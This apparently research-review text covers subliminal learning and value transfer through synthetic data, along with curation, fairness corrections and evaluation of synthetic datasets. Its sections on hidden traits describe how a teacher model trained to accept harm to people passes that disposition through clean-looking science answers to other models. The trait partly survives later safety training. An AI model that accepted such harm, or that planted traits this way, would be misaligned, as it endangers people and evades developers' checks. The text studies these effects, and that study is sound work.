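Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks. When the teacher favored cats, the students named cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. For other animals, the effect peaked at higher ranks or didn't appear at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

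Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed this in November in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with one shared rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3% of the time.

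Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference once the training data reached 500,000 sequences. So LoRA is not necessary for subliminal learning, but it greatly reduces the data required. The extra sequences had to be new. At high LoRA ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

A low rank is a form of regularisation, meaning a restriction on how freely training can change a model. Developers often use regularisation to prevent unwanted side effects, but here it strengthened the preference the student acquired. Adding a penalty for large changes to the LoRA weights did the same, and with a well-chosen penalty, a rank-256 student acquired the preference about as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 student. Feng and colleagues suggest that a simple preference is an easy way to account for the teacher's numbers, and that regularisation favours simple solutions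 over memorising each list. If they are right, more complicated traits may need a higher rank to pass to the student.

Their figures show how much of the trait can pass to the student under favourable conditions. For each rank, they report results at the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly while leaving the student able to write coherent text. A developer would usually choose the learning rate that worked best for the intended task, which might transfer less of the trait.

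### Matching prompts

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's question. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The next table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves with different prompts in training and testing. Each figure is the highest percentage at any rank from 2 to 256, and the untrained baseline was 8.9%.

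| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 13.3 | 97.9 |
| Empty | 2.6 | 19.9 | 19.1 |

A student trained with the Qwen prompt named wolves half the time with that prompt but only about 13% of the time with an empty one. Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt also named wolves about 13% of the time with an empty prompt. Qwen may simply name wolves that often with an empty prompt, in which case no trait had passed.

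Matching the prompts didn't guarantee a strong effect. Students of the owl-loving teacher named owls at most 1.5% of the time when the ChatGPT prompt was used in both training and testing, compared with up to 21.4% for matching Qwen prompts.

Nief and colleagues enabled and disabled the LoRA add-on for individual words to find out where the preference was stored. Most of the effect remained when the add-on was active only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and little remained when it was active everywhere else. The student had apparently tied the preference to that word, which appeared in every training example.

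Feng and colleagues do not challenge this finding, since they tested their student models with the same default prompt they had used in training. A developer who changes the system prompt after training may remove the effect without knowing it was there, but the finding offers limited reassurance because many developers will train and release a model with the same prompt.

### A direction inside the model

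The best developed explanation is that the student copies a shift in the teacher's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A steering vector is a direction that someone can add to those activations to change the model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that telling a teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector. They calculated two vectors:

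v_teacher = average of [activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral one]

v_student = average of [activations after training − activations before training]

For the second vector, they used a neutral instruction both times. As training went on, the student's vector pointed more and more in the same direction as the teacher's. Students of neutral teachers showed little such movement.

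They then added and removed the vectors to test cause and effect. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, the numbers passed on almost none of the preference, even though the instruction was still in place. When they deleted the instruction and added v_teacher instead, the numbers did pass it on. Adding v_student to an untrained model made it name the animal more often, and undoing the shift along v_student in a trained model removed more than half of the effect.

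A simplified case shows how numbers could reveal a preference for cats. Let N be the matrix that turns a model's activations into scores for the next number. Adding v to the teacher's activations changes those scores by Nv. If the student starts with no shift and training reduces the squared difference between the two models' scores, the first step moves the student's activations in the direction NᵀNv. Its overlap with the teacher's direction is

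v · NᵀNv = |Nv|²

which is never negative. If the teacher's direction affects the numbers at all, the student starts to move towards it.

However, the student may copy only part of the direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates, number scores depend only on the first, and the cat score is the sum of both. Shifting the teacher by (1, 1) raises its cat score by 2. A student that matches the teacher's numbers learns (1, 0), which raises its cat score by 1. If the cat score is instead the second coordinate minus the first, and the teacher's shift is (1, 2), the teacher's cat score rises by 1 but the student's falls by 1. Something similar might explain why some Qwen students came to name elephants, dogs and tigers less often.

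The explanation also accounts for two other patterns. Preferences should pass only if a vector can produce them, and when Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, the preferences they could produce by steering were mostly the ones that passed through numbers. Neither steering nor subliminal learning worked at all for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Different models also represent ideas along different directions, so a shift that explains one model's numbers will usually be meaningless in another. Feng and colleagues did find transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

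In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used student models that had acquired a preference from training on numbers to read the prompts for an image generator. The generator then drew the students' favourite animals more often, but preferences for a colour or style did not carry over. Much of the change in how the students represented images was the same for every image, as expected if the change came from a single vector.

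Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector does not explain the whole effect. Their claim that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, looks too strong. Feng and colleagues obtained the effect with a plain optimiser by using 100,000 different sequences and a much higher learning rate.

A single steering vector also seems too simple to carry a skill. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student built on the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a model steered with the best vector they found reached 48.8%. When the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model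 was never right. A student from a different model family, trained on answers from the same kind of teacher, did not improve.

### The few words that differ

Researchers have also studied which parts of the training data carry the trait. Two teachers with different preferences would usually choose the same next number or word. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues called the few positions where the teachers would choose differently "divergence tokens". When they excluded those positions from training on number sequences, the preference largely stopped passing to the student.

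This is compatible with the steering explanation. The vector describes what changes inside the student, while divergence tokens are the places in the data where the vector's influence shows. If a cat-loving teacher would write 533 next and an owl-loving teacher would write 538, the last digit helps a student distinguish between them. A number that both would write, such as 412, does little to help.

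### Correct answers to science questions

In October, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a more realistic case in *Imprinting*, with useful training data and students that were not copies of the teacher. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B by training it on the same 22 scenarios, such as whether to take a system offline for a safety patch. One version learned to accept the risk of harm and the other to avoid it.

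The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions with step-by-step explanations. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly and took one correct answer from each. The students therefore trained on the same questions, and their data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen used LoRA at rank 64, so the results may not apply to full fine-tuning.

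They measured harm avoidance with ManagerBench, which makes a model choose between an operational goal and avoiding a risk to people. In one scenario, much faster deliveries come with a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The figures below are the percentages of scenarios in which each student avoided the harm.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
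|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Every student model scored higher when it was trained on data from the higher-scoring teacher. The difference was largest in Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from the same company as the teachers, but it also appeared in Mistral's Ministral and IBM's Granite. The teachers scored 24.9% and 56.3%, a difference of 31 points, and the students inherited between about half and nine-tenths of it. In the distillation test by Liu and colleagues, the students inherited less than a tenth. The two experiments used different teachers, traits and tasks, so it is hard to tell which of these made the effect so much larger here.

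Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than they had before, but much less often than after learning from the unaltered teacher. Part of what the students learned may also have been general caution. When only property was at risk, the Qwen student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the practical option 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher.

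The random seed used in training affected the size of the gap but not its direction. Tang and Yen's first Qwen run produced a gap of 27.7 points, and repeating the training with two other seeds produced gaps of 18.7 and 23.2. For Granite, the three gaps were 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7 points.

Tang and Yen also checked whether divergence tokens carried the trait. They gave both altered teachers the text preceding each word of an answer. A word counted as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote it would choose it again and the other teacher would choose a different word. These tokens made up about 2% of positions and were often ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "outcome". Tang and Yen then trained some new students that did not learn from those positions, and others that did not learn from the same number of random positions.

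| Student | Gap with full answers | Gap without random positions | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Excluding the divergence tokens removed 29% of Qwen's gap and 59% of Granite's, with no significant loss of accuracy on science questions. Granite's result is more convincing because its remaining gap of 9.5 is well below what any of the three seeds produced with nothing excluded, while Qwen's remaining gap of 19.6 is larger than what one of its seeds produced.

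Paraphrasing the answers with another model before training did not remove the difference for any student. It could also add the paraphraser's own influence. When Ministral rewrote the answers, the Qwen students avoided harm less often than before training, whichever teacher had written the originals. Even the harm-avoiding teacher's answers lowered their rate of harm avoidance by about 10 points. This may be because Ministral had the lowest harm avoidance of the three models to begin with.

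The difference can pass without any text from the teacher. In another test, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored how probable each word was. The gap between students of the two altered teachers was about 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite.

Later safety training did not fully remove the trait either. Tang and Yen trained students of the harm-accepting and unaltered teachers with DPO on pairs of safer and less safe replies. Harm avoidance rose in all of them, but a gap of 13 points remained between the two groups for Qwen, and 7 points for Granite. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples instead reduced harm avoidance to less than 8% in all students and made them comply with more harmful requests.

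The effect was weaker when the teachers came from another model family. Tang and Yen altered Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in the same way, which produced teachers 27 points apart. The gap between these teachers' students was 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason.

The students also showed no consistent pattern on two standard tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. But the altered teachers scored almost the same as each other on those tests, so there was little difference for the students to inherit, and the result doesn't show that refusal habits can't pass in the same way.

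It is unclear whether this is the same process as subliminal learning from numbers. A purely model-specific signal should not pass so strongly from Qwen to Granite. Explanations in ordinary language may contain slight habits of reasoning or emphasis that any model can learn. Feng and colleagues describe a related case, where a teacher's preference reached other models through filtered answers to everyday instructions. Human readers could often still identify the preference in the text.

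### Behaviour that rarely shows

Traits that affect most of a teacher model's output pass to student models more easily than behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that broad knowledge of a test's subject could pass through a teacher's text, and sometimes even through number sequences, although many of the gains were small. Behaviour that the teacher showed only under a particular condition hardly passed through text at all, but it passed much more strongly when the students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word.

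Dubiński and colleagues also got conditional behaviour to pass through sampled text, but only partially and with 50 times as much data as they needed when training the student on the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, they trained a teacher on an arbitrary rule for turning four numbers into four others. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text learned part of the rule. A student trained only on the text learned to answer with four numbers, but its answers were no better than always giving the average.

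Sampling explains much of the difference. If a hidden trait raises the probability of some word from 10% to 11%, a student that sees only the chosen words would need about 3,600 examples of the same choice before the increase was twice the typical sampling error. A minority opinion that a teacher expresses only on one subject probably affects its word choices on other subjects even less, so a student trained on its writing about those other subjects is unlikely to acquire the opinion.

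## Can developers choose which values synthetic data carries?

Developers can change the values that synthetic data carries by selecting among a generator's outputs, correcting the generator, or writing new data to teach a value. Each method has worked in experiments, but selection tends to make the data less varied, a corrected generator can produce data that is much less useful, and a taught value may fade during later training. Someone must also decide which patterns in the source data are errors and which are facts.

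### Selecting the outputs people prefer

Users have already selected much of the synthetic material online. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public collection of training images, includes only the pictures users picked. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out what happens when generators repeatedly train on outputs selected this way in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024).

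Suppose a generator produces two kinds of answer, A and B. People see the answers in pairs, and when a pair contains one of each, they pick A 60% of the time. If A's share of the output is p, both answers are A with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share of the picked answers is therefore

p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

If each new generator learns this share exactly, an even split becomes 55% A after one round, 60% after two, 65% after three and 89% after ten. Once B is rare, it loses about a fifth of its remaining share every round, so it eventually disappears even though people in this example like it almost as much as A.

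Ferbach and colleagues give each output x a reward r(x), a number for how much people like it. A person who sees K outputs picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If K is very large, one round changes the probability of x from p(x) to

p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

Outputs that people like more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r measures how much people like an output, keeps rising as long as people like some outputs better than others. The process stops only when the best-liked outputs are the only ones left, and these keep their original proportions to one another.

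With a very large K, ten rounds of picking have the same effect as fully training a model directly on human preferences with β = 0.1, the setting Liu and colleagues used for DPO.

Keeping real data in every training set can prevent A from taking over. In the example, A's share of the output settles at about 55% if half of each training set is the original 50/50 data, and at about 79% if a tenth is. If a fraction f of every training set is real and the generator learns the mixture perfectly, no case can fall below f times its original share. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the output can move from the real data, but only if synthetic data makes up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of options in each choice (so less than a quarter for a choice among four pictures). These results assume unlimited samples, and rare cases could still disappear by chance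 when samples are finite.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten kinds of animal and vehicle, using an image classifier in place of the people. When airplanes earned the highest reward and the generator learned only from selected pictures, its output collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds. In another test, pictures earned more reward the more confidently the classifier could identify them, whatever they showed. The ten kinds still became increasingly unequal in number, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A filter can therefore favour certain groups even if it was designed to measure only quality. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the ten kinds stayed roughly equal in number and the average reward still rose.

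Real data gives less protection against people who pick outputs to do harm. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that a limited amount of real data did not defend a generator against malicious selection. The theory also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, so they could drift. In the example, people who see mostly A might come to like it more, and B would then disappear sooner.

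### Filtering against incomplete data

Developers also use selection to keep out bad synthetic data, often by comparing it with real examples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the real examples are incomplete. For example, a hospital with mostly elderly patients might keep only the synthetic records that most resemble its own, and so throw out realistic records of children.

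This kind of filter can defeat the protection that comes from adding synthetic data to old data instead of replacing it. Suppose the data follows a bell curve and the filter keeps the outputs closest to the centre. If the variance of the kept outputs is lower than that of the existing data by a fraction ψ, then after round t the variance V of all the data is about

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ × (1 − ψ/(t + 1))

The new outputs make up only 1/(t + 1) of the data, so each round removes less variance than the last, but the variance still shrinks towards zero. Keeping the quarter of outputs nearest the centre makes ψ about 0.97, which leaves about 10% of the original variance after ten rounds and about 1% after a hundred. Without a filter, adding 100 outputs per round would preserve about 98% of the variance on average, however many rounds followed. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance declines in this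 general pattern, at a speed that depends on the filter.

For their main experiment, they trained an image generator, then divided real images unevenly among ten imaginary institutions. In each round, they generated four candidates for every image they kept, added the kept images to a growing pool, and trained the next generator on a sample from the pool. They left the original images out of the pool, which probably made the decline worse. The table shows results after ten rounds. Distance measures how much the overall features of generated images differ from those of real images, so lower is better. Recall measures variety, as in the experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues.

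| How they selected pictures | CIFAR-10, distance | CIFAR-10, recall | STL-10, distance | STL-10, recall | Faces, distance | Faces, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 | 95 | 0.53 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the average real image | 116 | 0.35 | 111 | 0.58 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Best match to correlations in real images | 115 | 0.47 | 131 | 0.55 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Blended reference | 85 | 0.57 | 69 | 0.63 | 75 | 0.62 |
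| Scores from every institution | 71 | 0.58 | 65 | 0.71 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of everyday objects and animals, the two filters with skewed references produced greater distances than random selection. The evidence that they reduce variety is weaker, because only one filter, on CIFAR-10, had clearly lower recall than random selection, and both filters raised recall on STL-10 and on faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a skewed reference is useful. When each institution had a representative sample, filtering also helped on CIFAR-10.

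The last two rows show the proposed remedies, which let institutions cooperate without exchanging raw records. In one, a server builds a blended reference by sending out a draft dataset, which each institution moves partway towards its own data. The server then averages the results and repeats the process. In the other, every institution scores each candidate picture. The selection gives less credit each time another picture suits the same institution, so it favours a set that suits all of them.

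Both remedies worked well, but neither can restore a case that no institution has. Qiao and colleagues also warn that a biased majority could skew the reference toward its view. Their method has no formal privacy guarantee unless the institutions add differential privacy, and the noise this introduces could again hide small groups.

### Hiding a person's group

A developer who considers an association in the source data unfair can correct the generator instead of filtering its output. One way is to assign sex or race at random in the synthetic records, though this does not make a classifier trained on them fair. In *FairGAN* (2018), Xu, Yuan and colleagues tested random assignment on the 1994 US census records, in which the share of people with high incomes was 19.9 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gap fell to 0.3 points in the synthetic file, but columns such as occupation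 could still reveal a real person's sex, so a classifier could learn to mark down people in jobs held mostly by women.

FairGAN therefore changes the other columns too. Like PATE-GAN, it trains a generator against a discriminator, but it adds a second discriminator that predicts each synthetic person's sex from the rest of the record. The generator is trained to make both wrong. The income gap in the synthetic file fell to 4.1 points. A simple classifier that predicted sex from the other columns was wrong 39% of the time, compared with 15% on the real data. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the records still contained some information about sex.

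Hiding sex this way makes men's and women's records look alike in every column, including those unrelated to discrimination. The file therefore misrepresents how men's and women's lives differ.

### Cutting causal links

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono et al., 2021) presents a more selective method based on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each column in the data has its own small generator, which takes as input only the columns with arrows leading into that column. To cut the arrow from race to loan approval, DECAF gives the approval generator a randomly drawn race instead of the synthetic person's own, which stays unchanged in the file. Cutting an arrow requires no retraining, so a developer can produce several files under different definitions of fairness.

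The first definition removes only the direct arrow from the protected characteristic to the outcome, while the strictest removes every path between them. A compromise keeps paths through columns that the user considers legitimate reasons for a difference. For example, a user might let education affect hiring through a résumé but stop race from affecting loans through a postcode.

Van Breugel and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic census records and tested them on real people's records. The gap below is the difference between men and women in how often the classifiers predicted a high income.

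| Training data | AUROC | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 80.7% | 18.0 |
| FairGAN | 76.6% | 9.7 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 78.1% | 19.8 |
| DECAF, direct arrow cut | 76.5% | 5.4 |
| DECAF, legitimate paths kept | 76.9% | 3.9 |
| DECAF, every path cut | 67.2% | 0.1 |

Later evaluations of DECAF are less favourable. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) found that, of the generators compared, DECAF best balanced privacy and fairness but produced the least useful data. Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues note in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy for Fair and Private Data Generation* (2025) that other researchers have criticised DECAF for doing little to reduce unfairness.

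Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested whether the problem was DECAF's generator or the cuts. They applied the cuts to ten generators in 2,640 runs on the census data and COMPAS, the criminal records that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. DECAF's own census tables were very unrealistic. On average, about 60% of its records would have had to change cells to match a real two-way table, compared with about 5% for MST.

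The next table gives their census results, averaged within each family of generators. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into records, and TabPFN is a model pretrained to make predictions from tables.

| Generators | Gap, no cuts | Gap, legitimate paths kept | Gap, every path cut | AUROC, no cuts | AUROC, legitimate paths kept | AUROC, every path cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on tables of counts | 21.0 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 79.4% | 73.7% | 64.0% |
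| Adversarial networks | 16.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 77.0% | 61.2% | 53.5% |
| Diffusion models | 15.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 49.3% |
| TabPFN | 20.0 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 84.6% | 65.5% | 48.9% |

The cuts reduced the gap in every family, but some of the improvement could come from lost accuracy, because a classifier that guesses, with an AUROC of 50%, also treats men and women alike. To test this, Golob and colleagues scrambled the outcomes in uncut synthetic data until the classifier lost as much accuracy as it had with the cuts. Cutting every path did only slightly better than this noise, which closed 98% as much of the gap over 11 datasets with TabPFN and 96% as much with diffusion models. Compared with cuts that kept the legitimate paths, the noise closed 82% and 75% as much of the gap.

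Golob and colleagues also report that the cuts barely changed how closely the synthetic tables matched the real ones. Their measure of similarity averages over all pairs of columns, and the cuts affect only a few of them. A publisher who relied on that measure could release a file that looked realistic but was almost useless for predicting income.

Developers can instead leave the synthetic data alone and adjust the classifier's predictions afterwards. In a comparison using MST at ε = 10, the best adjustment reduced the gap on COMPAS to 2.3 points, while cutting every path left 14.8. On the census data, the adjustment left 1.5 points and the cuts left 0.6. But whoever trains the classifier can skip the adjustment, while a cut in the generator affects everyone who uses the file.

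### Inventing more members of a small group

If a dataset has too few records from a group, a developer can generate more. Cofone and colleagues object that the few real records may not contain the information needed to do this. To invent résumés of successful women for Amazon's hiring program, someone would have to judge how many women the company had unfairly passed over, and whether future successful women would resemble the women or the men it had already hired.

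The extra records can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose 50% of successful women studied engineering, but a company has records of only 20 successful women, and 14 of them (70%) did. An estimate from 20 records is typically off by about 11 percentage points, so an analyst would treat the 70% with caution. If a generator turns the 20 records into 2,000, about 70% will still be engineers, but anyone who thinks the records describe real people will expect an error of only one point.

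Balancing can still help, because it changes how much each group counts during training. A classifier trained on 980 men and 20 women can do badly on the women with little effect on its average error. If women make up half the training data, errors on women count as much as errors on men, even if the records contain nothing new about women. This may be why the quotas used by Wyllie and colleagues and the balanced datasets of Bullwinkel and colleagues often made classifiers fairer.

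A developer could get much the same benefit by giving the 20 real records more weight, without making them look like 2,000 people. Cofone and colleagues add that invented members of a small group may resemble the few real members closely enough to expose those real people.

### Documents that teach concern for animals

Developers can also have a language model write text that teaches a value the source data hardly contains. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried this with compassion for animals, which ordinary safety training rarely covers.

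Researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, write about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports. A template varied the institution, the field and the line of reasoning, but always included the claim that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account and that leads to better results, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. The template picked institutions at random from a list, so the documents presumably credited many of them with findings they had never made.

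Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They tested both with 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife, and a language model graded the replies on up to 13 criteria. They then continued training both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Later training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
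|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but their advantage was gone after 5,000 examples. The second copy's score rose by 11 points during training that never mentioned animals, so part of the score must reflect general skill at answering questions. The first copy's final score of 52.2% is therefore weak evidence that any of the taught compassion survived.

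The initial comparison also gave the documents an advantage, because the first copy was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on only 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the replies, so it may have scored answers higher if they resembled its own writing. In another test, documents written by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, against 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but they have not checked whether human graders would agree with its scores.

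A comparison with documents about urban density is better evidence that the subject mattered. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on the animal questions, and the one trained on urban density documents scored 44.8%. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom they never mentioned, and this difference remained after instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change in power-seeking, resistance to harmful requests or general ability.

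Values taught this way may last longer under other conditions. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2025), Tice and colleagues found that documents describing AI systems as well or badly behaved shifted models' behaviour in the same direction, and that the effect persisted through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their own results differed because they started with a model that already followed instructions, while Tice and colleagues started with base models. That can't fully explain the difference, because one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments also started with a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score. The two studies also differed in the amount of training and the value taught.

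### Errors and facts

How removing a pattern affects accuracy depends on whether the pattern was true. Van Breugel and colleagues altered real credit decisions by falsely denying credit to some members of one ethnic group. They trained generators on the altered data and tested classifiers on the original data. Cutting the link between ethnicity and credit made the classifiers more accurate, because the link was an error the researchers had added. In the census experiment, the test data contained the same association between sex and income as the training data, so removing it lowered accuracy. Few developers have unaltered data they could use to check whether a pattern is true.

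Causal cuts also depend on which columns the user treats as legitimate reasons for a difference in income. In one version of the census experiment by Golob and colleagues, occupation was treated as legitimate. In a narrower version, only education and working hours were. If employers kept women out of well-paid occupations, the first version would preserve the effects of that discrimination, while the narrower one would remove them along with any differences that came from women's own choices. The census records don't show why people entered their occupations, so the generator can't separate the effects of discrimination from those of choice.

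People may influence which values synthetic data carries without knowing it, because developers can use their ratings to select outputs. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of ratings of AI-generated images. Its documentation warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Other developers trained a model on those ratings and used it to select images for LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset for training image generators. Raters who had only judged which pictures they liked thus helped determine what later generators learned to draw.

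## How can one check what was kept and what was lost?

No single score shows what synthetic data has kept from its source, so a thorough check needs several measurements. One can compare group sizes, combinations of characteristics, and the number of rare cases in the two datasets, test downstream models separately on each group, and examine the finished model's opinions and choices.

Losses in small groups are the hardest to see in overall scores. If 1% of the people in a test set speak a minority language and a model's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 50%, its total accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. A gain of half a point for everyone else would hide the loss. Perplexity can even improve while bias grows, as it did in the experiment with biographies. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) therefore recommends checking the quality of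 synthetic data separately for each subgroup.

### Group sizes and combinations

The simplest check is to compare each group's share of the source with its share of the synthetic data. This reveals groups that have shrunk or vanished, but some measures show the loss much more clearly than others. Suppose a column has ten categories, and one with a 1% share disappears from the synthetic copy. The total variation distance is only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) uses the ratio of counts, a measure from official statistics that divides the smaller of the two counts in each category by the larger. The missing category scores zero, and the average over all ten falls from a perfect 1 to about 0.89, because small categories count as much as large ones.

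Checking one column at a time misses broken relationships between columns. *CoRTeC* (2026) compared real records with records whose outcomes had been shuffled at random. If the outcome were income, the shuffled file would have the right number of high earners, but income would no longer depend on education. Single-column measures could not distinguish the two files, but every measure of relationships could.

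*How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a broader measure, which averages the distance between synthetic and set-aside real records over tables of one to five columns. But a table of five columns with ten categories each has 100,000 cells, so in a file of 10,000 people most cells would be empty and chance alone would cause large differences.

To allow for chance, *CoRTeC* also measures how far a real sample of the same size is from the full data. A check on a single group should use a real sample the size of that group. If ten categories are equally common, a random sample of 10,000 real people will typically be about 0.012 from the true distribution, and a sample of 100 about 0.12. A synthetic group of 100 people that is 0.12 from the true distribution is therefore about as accurate as a real sample of that size.

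A very close match can be a bad sign, because a generator that memorised the 20 members of a small group would score almost perfectly on all these measures. Privacy attacks succeed most often where a generator has overfitted in this way, according to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*.

### Results for each group

The usual test of whether synthetic data is useful, according to *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), is to compare models trained on it with models trained on real data, as the census and hospital experiments did. Repeating this comparison for each group can reveal a lost pattern that involves many columns, even if nobody thought to tabulate those columns together.

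The test misses errors that don't affect the chosen task. In the census experiments by Andrey and colleagues, for example, the tables for some groups were inaccurate, but income predictions for those groups lost little accuracy. The test also can't reveal inherited prejudice if the real test records contain the same prejudice, because a model that repeats it will score well.

Measuring a model's accuracy on a small group precisely takes a large test set. If a model is right about 80% of 100 people from the group, the 95% margin of error is about eight points in either direction. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 1,500 people. If the group makes up 1% of the population, evaluators need either a random test set of about 150,000 people or extra records collected from the group.

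Generation is also random, so one synthetic dataset may be unusually good or bad. Pilgram and El Emam (2025) say in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation* that evaluations must account for this. A developer can do so by generating several datasets and training a model on each. Three may be too few, since *CoRTeC* notes that a statistical test based on three random seeds has little power to detect differences.

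### Counting rare cases

If a generator produces some case with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the number of outputs needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The last column of the table gives the number of outputs needed for about an 80% chance of detecting that a case has lost half its share, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

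| Share in the source | Outputs needed to see the case once | Outputs needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200,000 |

If a case never appears in n outputs, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 outputs therefore suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000, but does not show that the case has disappeared.

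Seeing a case once also does not show that it is as common as it was in the source data. If its rate has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it still has a 78% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 outputs. In 20,000 outputs, it should appear about 20 times if its rate is unchanged and about 10 times if its rate has halved.

Someone checking many rare cases will also get false alarms, where a case seems lost but was only missed by the sample. If the source contains 100 kinds of case, each with a share of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 outputs from a generator that reproduces those shares exactly will miss about five of them. It takes about 7,600 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing all 100.

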